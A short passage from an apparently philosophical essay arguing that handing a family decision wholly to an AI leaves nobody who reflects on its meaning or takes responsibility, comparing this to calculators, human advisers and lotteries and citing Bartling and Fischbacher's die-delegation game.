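If the son hands the decision over completely, nobody may have thought about what the move will mean to her and taken responsibility for the answer. This is the best candidate in these arguments for a difference in kind. Notebooks and calculators never left such a gap, because they didn't supply verdicts on people's lives. Human advisers did, but they could think about what a decision meant and take responsibility for their advice. The nearest precedents are lotteries and rigid rules, but people still hold someone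 responsible when a lottery decides. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, they punished players who left the choice to a die.
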